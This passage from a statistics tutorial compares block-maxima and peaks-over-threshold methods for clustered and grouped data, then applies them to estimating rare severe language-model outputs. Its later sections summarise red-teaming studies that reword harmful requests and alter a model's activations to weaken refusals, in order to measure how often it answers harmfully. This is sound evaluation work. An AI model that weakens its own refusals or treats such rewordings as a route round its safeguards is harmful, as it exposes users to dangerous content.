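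## Dependent observations and the quantity being estimated

Most of the results so far assume independent observations, but extremes in river flows, storms and market losses tend to arrive in clusters. BM and POT still estimate the same γ in that case, but BM's location and scale describe block maxima, while POT's threshold and scale describe single observations.

### The extremal index

Consider a stationary series in which events far apart in time are nearly independent. For a high level x, the maximum of r successive observations is at most x with probability of about

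F(x)^(θr),

where θ is the extremal index, a number from 0 to 1. A block of r observations thus has roughly the same maximum as θr independent ones. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, explain why 1/θ is the average cluster size. Among blocks with at least one observation above a high threshold, it is the average number of such observations.

Independent observations have θ = 1, and so do some dependent ones, such as a normal series whose correlations fade fast enough that extremes do not cluster in the limit. Clustering is stronger with heavy tails. If each value is φ times the previous one plus noise from Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the absolute values have θ = 1 − |φ|^ν. With φ = 0.5, θ is 0.94 for ν = 4 and 0.5 for ν = 1, which has heavier tails.

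One simple estimator of θ splits the sample into k disjoint blocks. For each block, it takes the number of observations in the whole sample that exceed the block's maximum and divides that number by k. The average of these ratios estimates 1/θ.

### Two sets of parameters

Raising a GEV distribution to the power θ gives another GEV distribution with the same γ. If a and b are the scale and location for independent observations, the maxima of clustered observations have

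- scale ã = aθ^γ;
- location b̃ = b − a(1 − θ^γ)/γ, or b + a ln θ when γ = 0.

Bücher and Zhou write that neither parameter changes when γ = 0, but this is true only of the scale.

They argue that the choice of method should depend mainly on the quantity being estimated. Suppose the analyst wants either the level that one observation exceeds with probability p or the level that a block maximum exceeds with probability q. The formulas below use r = n/k and c = −ln(1 − q), which is close to q when q is small.

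| Quantity | POT | BM |
|---|---|---|
| High quantile | t + σ[(rp)^(−γ) − 1]/γ | b̃ + ã[(θrp)^(−γ) − 1]/γ |
| Return level | t + σ[(c/θ)^(−γ) − 1]/γ | b̃ + ã[c^(−γ) − 1]/γ |

With peaks over threshold, the extremal index θ is needed only to estimate the return level, while with block maxima it is needed only to estimate the high quantile. The return-level formula printed in Bücher and Zhou has an extra factor of r compared with the one in Bücher and Segers.

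This division applies to POT fits that use every exceedance. Many hydrologists keep only the peak of each cluster and count clusters instead of observations. Such a fit gives return levels directly, but recovering the frequency of single observations also requires the cluster sizes.

### A moving maximum

Let Z₁, Z₂, … be independent Fréchet values, each at most z with probability exp[−1/(2z)], and let Xᵢ be the larger of Zᵢ and Zᵢ₊₁. Then each Xᵢ is at most x with probability F(x) = exp(−1/x), so γ = 1. High values of X come in pairs. For example, the Z values 2, 7, 1, 3, 12, 4 give the X values 7, 7, 3, 12, 12.

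The maximum of 20 successive X values is the maximum of 21 Z values, so it is at most x with probability

exp(−21/(2x)) = F(x)^10.5.

With 20 independent observations, the exponent would be 20. As the blocks grow, the exponent divided by r approaches θ = 1/2. *Extremal properties of max-autoregressive moving average processes for modelling extreme river flows* (D'Arcy and Tawn, 2024) derives a general formula for θ. For a moving maximum, it reduces to the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights, which is 1/2 for two equal weights.

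Now suppose an analyst knows the distribution of the block maxima perfectly but treats the observations as independent.

- The level that one observation in 100,000 exceeds is about 100,000. The BM formula without θ gives 10.5/(20 × 0.00001) = 52,500, which one observation in 52,500 exceeds.
- The level that one block in 100 exceeds is 1,045. The POT formula without θ gives 1,990, which only one block in 190 exceeds.

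In the first case, the analyst understates the frequency of extreme observations by almost half. With long blocks, omitting θ from BM multiplies the estimated frequency by θ for any γ. The error in the level depends much more on γ. At γ = 0 and θ = 1/2, the estimated level is too low by ln 2, or 0.69 scale units, which is small when the once-in-100,000 level lies 8.5 scale units above the location.

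### What clustering does to variance and bias

A cluster of exceedances carries less information than the same number of independent exceedances, so clustering usually raises POT's variance. In the moving maximum, every very high value appears twice, and the variance of the Hill estimator doubles from γ²/k to 2γ²/k. The maxima of long disjoint blocks are nearly independent even in a time series, so dependence does not change BM's asymptotic variance. Sliding blocks have a lower asymptotic variance, which dependence does not change either.

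For BM, clustering instead increases the bias. According to *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series*, a block of r clustered observations has the same approximation error as a block of θr independent ones. The bias of the ML estimates is therefore θ^ρ times what it would be with independent data, or twice as large if θ = 1/2 and ρ = −1. Bücher and Zhou report that most POT estimators have the same bias with clustered data as with independent data.

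Bücher and Zhou prefer POT for high quantiles partly because estimates of θ are often quite variable. This variability matters less for very high levels. *Asymptotic theory* proves that, far enough into the tail, the error in θ no longer affects the asymptotic distribution of BM's quantile estimate, because the error in γ dominates. At γ = 0, overestimating θ by 20% lowers the estimated level by only 0.18 scale units, but it lowers the estimated frequency of a given level by 17%. The case for POT is therefore stronger when the analyst needs a frequency that is not extremely small.

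### Comparing the variance of return levels

Vorstermans's (2019) master's thesis *Return level estimation*, supervised by Zhou, compares how the two methods estimate the level that one block in y exceeds. The POT estimator combines the Hill estimator with an estimate of θ, while the BM estimator fits a two-parameter Fréchet distribution. Both use the same k, which is small enough for bias to be negligible.

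For independent observations, the asymptotic variances of the relative error are

- POT: γ²(1 + L²)
- BM: γ²[1 + (6/π²)(L + 0.423)²]

where L = −ln[−ln(1 − 1/y)], which is close to ln y for large y. BM has the lower variance for y above 4.98, and the ratio approaches π²/6 as y grows. POT has the lower variance for y between 1.43 and 4.98, where the level lies close to the middle of the block maxima and needs little extrapolation.

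Vorstermans then studies two time series with heavy-tailed noise U. In the moving average Xᵢ = Uᵢ + φUᵢ₋₁, with φ between 0 and 1, BM again has the lower variance whenever y is above 4.98. In the autoregressive series Xᵢ = φXᵢ₋₁ + Uᵢ, Vorstermans finds many exceptions, mostly for small γ, and reports that BM is better for every φ and γ only when y is at least 155,000.

These exceptions come from an error in θ. The thesis uses θ = 1 − φ, which is correct only for γ = 1. The formula in Buriticá and colleagues corresponds to θ = 1 − φ^(1/γ). With φ = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and y = 10, the thesis's θ makes POT's variance 0.37 times BM's, while the correct θ makes it 2.3 times BM's. With the correct θ, BM has the lower variance for every φ and γ once y is above 4.98, as in the moving average.

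The table gives POT's variance divided by BM's. It uses the correct θ and extends the thesis's general formula to the moving maximum.

| Series | θ | One block in 10 | One in 100 | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1.13 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| Moving maximum of two values | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.99 | 2.56 |
| Autoregressive, φ = 0.5, γ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.97 | 2.32 | 2.53 |

Vorstermans concludes that BM is superior for return levels in general, but the calculation covers only heavy tails and an equal k, which favours BM. On the other hand, the thesis assumes that the analyst estimates θ from so many blocks that its error disappears, and including that error would probably make POT look worse. The thesis also assumes, without proof, several conditions that its limit theorems require.

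### Removing the clusters

An analyst can also try to thin the data until the remaining extremes are independent. A common rule ends a cluster after a fixed number of successive observations below the threshold and keeps only the cluster's highest value. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval road safety* (2023) explains that this number is hard to choose because the peaks remain dependent if it is too small and few peaks are left if it is too large. *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (2007) recommends this approach mainly for short, clearly separate clusters, preferably with a physical meaning, such as storms.

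Financial losses do not form such clusters. Kiriliouk and Zhou (2024), in *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series*, estimated θ at 0.20 for 15,605 daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.28. This suggests clusters of about five days, so keeping only every fifth return should have removed most of the clustering. But the estimates of θ rose only to between 0.29 and 0.50. Requiring more than 20 trading days between extremes left 1,155 returns, and θ was still only 0.44.

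They had more success with a model of how volatility changes from day to day. After they divided out the predicted volatility, the remaining values were consistent with θ = 1. The estimate then describes tomorrow's risk given recent volatility, whereas a POT fit to the original returns describes the average risk over all market conditions. When forecasting the loss level that should be exceeded on one day in 100, losses exceeded the model-based forecasts on an average of 2.8 of the following 250 days, close to the expected 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the fit to the original returns.

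### Grouped observations

Observations can also be dependent because they share a source, such as several measurements of one patient or several outputs from one prompt. Time-series theory relies on dependence that fades with distance in the sequence, but observations within a group have no such distance between them, and the order of the data may be arbitrary.

Kiriliouk and Zhou point out that a series in which each independent value appears m times in a row has θ = 1/m. Suppose an analyst uses blocks of 20 on 3,000 measurements from 1,500 patients, with two identical measurements per patient.

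If each pair is stored together, a block of twenty measurements contains only ten different values. Its maximum behaves like the maximum of ten independent measurements, so θ = 1/2, and BM estimates of single-measurement quantiles must be corrected for θ.

If the analyst shuffles the file, a measurement has only a 0.6% chance of sharing a block with its copy. Each block maximum then has nearly the same distribution as the maximum of 20 independent measurements, so BM needs almost no correction. But the two copies of a high value are usually the maxima of two different blocks, so the 150 maxima are no longer independent. For the Fréchet fit, this raises the variance of the estimate of γ from 0.608γ²/k to about 1.00γ²/k, which makes the usual standard error about 22% too small.

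The extremal index of grouped data therefore depends partly on how the file is sorted. POT uses the same 150 exceedances in either order, but they come from only about 75 patients, so the variance of the Hill estimator is again 2γ²/k.

Observations within a real group are rarely identical. They may be strongly correlated at ordinary levels and almost independent at extreme ones, as correlated normal values are. One can check for this by computing the average number of exceedances in groups that have at least one, and seeing whether it falls as the threshold rises.

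### Using whole groups

One solution is to apply either method to the group maxima, treating each as a single observation. If the groups are independent and of equal size, the maxima satisfy the independence assumption. The analyst then estimates how often a patient has at least one extreme measurement, rather than how often a measurement is extreme. If a single measurement exceeds x with probability p, a patient with m measurements has at least one above x with a probability between p and mp. The exact probability depends on how strongly the extremes cluster within patients.

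With BM, the analyst can also keep each group within a single block, for example by building blocks of 20 measurements from four patients with five measurements each. The block maxima are then independent and the ordinary standard errors apply, apart from approximation bias. The analyst still has to allow for clustering within patients when estimating a quantile of a single measurement.

The analyst can estimate that quantile directly by fitting POT to all the measurements, and can find the standard error by resampling whole groups. With 600 patients and five measurements each, this means fitting POT to all 3,000 measurements and resampling patients, keeping each patient's five measurements together.

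1. Fit the GP distribution to the k largest measurements and calculate the quantile.
2. Draw 600 patients at random with replacement, keeping all five measurements of each.
3. Find the new threshold, fit the distribution again and recalculate the quantile.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times and use the spread of the results as the measure of error.

Resampling whole patients preserves the dependence within each patient, so the analyst does not need to model it. Independent patients share no observations, so this method avoids the problem that made the segment bootstrap fail for sliding blocks, where neighbouring segments shared observations. A BM analyst can resample whole blocks in the same way if no patient's measurements fall in more than one block.

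Resampling groups measures the extra variance but does not reduce it or the approximation bias. It also needs exceedances from a reasonable number of groups. If 150 exceedances come from only eight patients, the results depend mostly on how often each patient appears in a draw, and the estimated error is unreliable.

When groups differ in size, the right weighting depends on the quantity being estimated. In an ordinary POT fit, a patient with 50 measurements has ten times the influence of a patient with five. This is appropriate for estimating the risk for a randomly chosen measurement. To estimate the risk for a measurement from a randomly chosen patient, the analyst should weight each measurement by one over the number of measurements from that patient.

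## Choosing a method for a few thousand model outputs

The developer has 3,000 outputs, each with a severity score, and wants to know about scores higher than any of these. No one appears to have published a direct comparison of BM and POT on language-model outputs. The developer therefore has to choose using theory and simulations for other kinds of data, and a few studies that estimate the tails of model scores without comparing the two methods.

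### What counts as one observation

Both methods need a score that varies continuously near the top. If the grader only marks outputs as pass or fail, all failures have the same score, so POT has no excesses of different sizes to fit, and each block maximum in BM can take only two values.

Pass-fail grades can still produce a continuous score for each prompt. Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a new output to a given query shows the behaviour. Grading only one output per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request, and gave at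 least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

More outputs from the same prompts cannot replace more prompts. Repeated outputs are independent draws from the model's responses to one prompt, but users in deployment keep sending new prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts cause nearly all severe outputs. If the developer takes 100 outputs from each of 30 prompts, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 30 is a dangerous prompt. A sample of 3,000 different prompts would contain about 30 dangerous ones.

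Angell and colleagues had a separate model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests, and found that the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

The developer should therefore draw 3,000 prompts independently, then either score one output from each to measure how often outputs are severe, or estimate each prompt's elicitation probability to measure how often prompts are dangerous. If the data already contain several outputs per prompt, the methods for grouped observations apply.

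In both cases, the result holds only for the distribution the prompts came from. Eshra and colleagues tested the same models under several artificial prompt distributions and found that the tail probabilities varied substantially. They warn against treating such probabilities as estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in deployment.

### Forecasts from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

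ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of 0.001 becomes a score of −1.9, 0.5 becomes 0.4 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The score has no upper limit, although the probability cannot exceed 1. The Gumbel-tail method then uses these scores.

1. Compute ψ for each of 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and keep the ten highest scores.
2. For each of the ten, take the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line to these logarithms by least squares.
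3. Extend the line to the level that one query in n exceeds, and convert that level back into a probability.

This is a form of POT with k = 10 and uses no blocks. A straight line on this plot means an exponential tail, so fitting one fixes γ at zero. The fit uses least squares instead of the maximum likelihood usual for POT. The name refers to the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is also approximately exponential.

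The case for γ = 0 is partly an analogy. When developers train larger models, the average loss falls roughly as a power of the computing effort, and Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more queries may work in a similar way. They also had only ten values, too few to estimate γ well. If γ is zero, large-sample formulas for maximum likelihood give its estimate a standard error of 0.32. An estimate of the once-in-100,000 level extrapolated from 1,000 queries would then have a standard error of about 5.8 scale units with γ estimated and 2.2 with γ fixed. These formulas aren't accurate for only ten values, but the difference is clear.

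Their main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. To avoid repeated sampling, they usually defined p as the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword within it. The alternative method fitted a normal distribution to all the ψ scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln p. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten.

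| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, one output per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, the Gumbel-tail error fell from about 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal error hardly changed. The two errors were almost equal when 100 queries were used to forecast for 10,000. They were also close in some tests of misaligned choices, such as power-seeking, when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions.

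These results support fitting the highest scores instead of the whole sample. They provide little evidence about how BM and POT compare, because neither forecast used blocks. They also don't test the choice of γ, since a normal distribution also has a limiting γ of zero.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts tended to be too high. They underestimated the highest elicitation probability in only 34% of cases. Jones and colleagues compare this with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method, but the benchmark should be about 63%. The forecast estimates the level that one query in n exceeds, and the largest of n independent queries would exceed even a perfectly accurate estimate of that level about 63% of the time.

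A slightly negative γ could explain the high forecasts. γ would be negative if even the most dangerous queries had elicitation probabilities well below 1. The least-squares fit may also contribute. If the regression predicts the log share from the score, as the published equation suggests, scatter among the ten points flattens the line and raises the extrapolated level.

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 real outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The keyword probabilities were much larger than those of a fixed sentence, which left less room for large errors on this scale.

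### Estimating each query's risk directly

Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a query. They use importance sampling, which draws outputs from a distribution that produces the rare event more often and then corrects for the change.

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse.
2. Sample outputs from the unsafe version and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
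3. Weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that generated it.
4. Add the weights and divide by the total number of outputs.

A harmful output that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of an output. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

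To forecast the worst case, they let F(τ) be the share of evaluation queries with an estimated risk of at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is then

1 − F(τ)^n.

BM starts from the same power of F but replaces it with a GEV distribution. Angell and colleagues use the observed shares directly and state that they do not rely on the limiting distributions, so their forecast uses neither BM nor POT.

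It also cannot extrapolate beyond the highest risk in the evaluation set. They tested it on 7,725 reworded queries, using 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. For a deployment set of that size, the forecast chance that at least one query exceeds a given risk level is about 90% just below the highest evaluated risk and zero just above it. The forecasts were accurate at the risk levels they tested, but the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both sets, so the deployment queries were similar to the evaluation queries.

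A developer with access to the weights could combine the two approaches by estimating the risk of each of 3,000 prompts with importance sampling, converting the estimates to ψ and fitting POT. The developer would then need to account for errors in the individual estimates, because some of the highest estimates would be high partly by chance.

### The once-in-100,000 score

If γ = 0, the developer's once-in-100,000 score lies L = ln 5,000 = 8.52 scale units above the threshold. An error of one unit in the threshold changes the estimated score by one unit, and an error of one unit in the scale changes it by 8.52 units. An error in γ is multiplied by L²/2, or 36.3, so an error of 0.1 changes the estimated score by about 3.6 units if the scale stays the same.

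The variance of the estimated level combines these multipliers with the variances and covariances of the fitted parameters. For POT with ML, k times the variance is 1 for the threshold, 2 for the scale and 1 for γ, and k times the covariance of scale and γ is −1. For BM with ML, the corresponding values come from inverting the information matrix that Dombry and Ferreira give. With blocks of 20, k and L are the same as for POT. The table lists k times each contribution to the variance of the level.

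| Source | POT with ML | BM with ML |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or location | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 145 | 47 |
| γ | 1,316 | 628 |
| Covariances | −618 | −104 |
| Total | 844 | 572 |
| Standard error with k = 150 | 2.37 | 1.95 |

For POT, the last line is √(844/150). If the developer fixes γ at zero, the total falls to L² + 1 = 73.5 and the standard error to 0.70. The corresponding BM fit uses a Gumbel distribution and has a standard error of 0.57. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing γ, and the choice between BM and POT matters much less.

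The uncertainty looks larger when the developer estimates how often a known score occurs. For a score whose true frequency is 1 in 100,000, a 95% upper limit from the POT likelihood in a typical sample would be about 1 in 6,500 with γ estimated and 1 in 34,000 with γ fixed at zero. Pass-fail counts would give a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the GP formula holds, the tail fit therefore lowers the limit by a factor of about six even without assuming that γ is zero.

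In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Luca Zhou (2026, not the Zhou cited earlier) applied POT with ML to toxicity scores and showed that a small sample can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and 100 exceedances, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise γ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the difference was 0.009. The pilot's apparent effect was only about one standard error, even though the GP distribution had passed a goodness-of-fit test.

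Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in γ between two models with 80% power takes at least 1,570 exceedances from each when γ is near zero. With 150 exceedances from each model, the smallest difference the developer could detect with that power is about 0.32. With 150 block maxima from each, it would be about 0.22, which is still too large for most comparisons between models.

### The risk of fixing γ at zero

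Fixing γ at zero reduces the standard error by more than two-thirds but introduces a bias if the true γ is not zero. POT with ML then sets the scale to the average excess, which is σ/(1 − γ) for GP data. The table shows the effect on the estimated once-in-100,000 level, in units of the true scale above the threshold.

| True γ | True level | Average estimate with γ fixed at 0 | Bias | Standard error with γ estimated |
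|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.1 | 7.1 | +3.0 | 0.6 |
| −0.1 | 5.7 | 7.7 | +2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 | −4.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 22.5 | 10.6 | −11.8 | 10.3 |

At γ = 0.1, fixing γ still gives a slightly smaller typical error than estimating it. But fixing it almost always understates the risk, and the usual standard error of about 0.8 does not include this bias. The fit would put the frequency of the true once-in-100,000 score at about 1 in 3.6 million, which is 36 times too low. This mistake may be hard to detect from the data, because with 150 exceedances the estimate of γ has a standard error of about 0.09.

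When γ is negative, the bias is on the cautious side. At γ = −0.1, the fit overstates the frequency of the once-in-100,000 score about ninefold. A capped score cannot have a positive limiting γ, but fixing γ at zero for such scores is safe only if the threshold is high enough for the limit to apply. Zhou's toxicity scores show that it may not be.

The developer should therefore estimate γ for the main result and also report the fit with γ = 0. The narrower interval from the second fit is justified only if there is outside evidence about γ, for example from much larger samples scored by the same grader on similar prompts.

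### Capped, tied and mixed scores

Zhou's scores came from Detoxify, a classifier that gives each output a toxicity probability between 0 and 1. Most scores were close to 0, and a few were close to 1. For Mistral-Nemo, the estimate of γ was 1.21 using the top 5% of scores and −1.01 using the top 1%. The first value suggests an extremely heavy tail, which a score capped at 1 cannot have in the limit. At the higher threshold, 9% of the exceedances were above 0.95, and this cluster near the cap pushed the estimate towards −1.

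Zhou then converted each score s to its logit, ln[s/(1 − s)], which has no upper limit. At the top 1%, the estimates of γ for the four models ranged from −0.18 to 0.00, and all four fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, but it is more accurate to call them light on the logit scale, because γ depends on the scale as well as on the outputs. For example, if the logit has an exponential tail (γ = 0) with scale parameter σ, the original score has γ = −σ.

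If σ is more than 1/2, this relation puts the original score's γ below −1/2, where the standard theory for maximum likelihood fails for both BM and POT. Converting the scores to logits makes γ zero, so the theory holds. The conversion does not change which outputs pass a given severity, so the developer can fit the logits and still report the frequency of scores above 0.99. The ψ score of Jones and colleagues has a similar effect, since it is close to −ln(1 − p) when p is near 1.

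No conversion can separate scores that are exactly equal. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 outputs receive the maximum score of 100. They make up 40% of the 150 exceedances in POT, and about 33% of blocks of 20 have a maximum of 100. These ties distort both fits, and the once-in-100,000 score is just 100. The developer needs a grader that can distinguish between the worst outputs.

Coarse scores cause the same problem below the cap. The StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used has only five possible scores, far too few for either fit. An elicitation probability estimated from 100 pass-fail outputs can take 101 values, but most prompts may score exactly zero.

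The GP distribution can fit a score without a cap poorly for other reasons. Zhou also scored outputs by how improbable their words were under another language model. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the GP distribution for every model at the top 5%, 3% and 1%. Many of the highest scores belonged to computer code, website boilerplate and stray formatting marks, so the tail mixed several kinds of text. Block maxima would have come from the same mixture. Reading the highest-scoring outputs before fitting either method is a quick way to find this problem.

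### Which method to use

If the developer has all 3,000 independent scores, POT with ML is the best default. It had the lowest total error in the published theoretical comparison, although its advantage was small and did not hold for every distribution. The stronger reasons are practical ones. Independent outputs have no natural blocks, so BM estimates depend on the arbitrary order of the scores. POT estimates are the same in any order, and the developer can change k in small steps.

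POT with about 320 exceedances can match the standard error of BM with 150 values for the once-in-100,000 score, if the GP formula still holds at the threshold that gives that many exceedances. BM's lower standard error with 150 values is therefore not a strong argument against POT.

The developer should choose a small set of thresholds in advance, such as the top 3%, 5% and 10%, and report the estimated level or frequency at each. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can mislead. Zhou found that two models seemed to differ in γ by 0.139 at one of five thresholds, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, but the difference did not meet Zhou's criteria at any of the other four.

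The developer can also test the forecasts on their own data, much as Jones and colleagues did. They can split the scores into ten sets of 300, fit the top 30 of each and forecast how many of the other 2,700 scores will pass a high level. This tests only a tenfold extrapolation, but the once-in-100,000 target is about 33 times as rare as one output in 3,000, so a good result is encouraging but not conclusive.

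For an uncapped score with a clearly positive γ, the all-block estimator of Oorschot and Zhou is a useful check because it also ignores the order of the scores. Its standard error is about 0.63γ/√k, or 0.015 if γ = 0.3 and k = 150, compared with 0.11 for the GP fit. It is more precise mostly because it uses a simpler model, which assumes that the zero of the score is meaningful. A large disagreement between the two estimates may mean that this assumption is wrong or that the limiting formulas do not yet hold.

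Several circumstances would favour BM instead:

- **Only the worst scores survive.** A monitoring system may store just the highest score from each batch of outputs. The batches should be of equal size, because at γ = 0, doubling the batch raises the location of the maxima by 0.69 scale units.
- **The question concerns the worst output in a batch, and outputs in a batch are related.** An example is the most severe action in a long session with an AI agent. BM then estimates the answer directly. If the outputs are independent, POT can answer the question too. A score that one output in 100,000 exceeds has about a 1% chance of appearing in a batch of 1,000.
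- **Each score is already a maximum.** If the grader rates every sentence and reports the worst, the scores may be close to a GEV distribution before the developer forms any blocks. Very short blocks could then have little bias.
- **The software offers only PWM.** For γ at or below zero, BM usually had the lower total error with that fitting method.

If the developer can still run the model, targeted sampling may be better than either method. Eshra and colleagues start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe outputs and generate variations of these prompts whose outputs are at least as severe. They repeat this at increasing levels of severity and multiply the conditional probabilities. If each level keeps the worst tenth, five levels reach an event of probability 1 in 100,000. They estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive outputs with as few as 200 evaluations,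 using only the models' responses. The developer must be able to generate controlled variations from a prompt distribution, so the procedure does not work with a fixed file of 3,000 scores.
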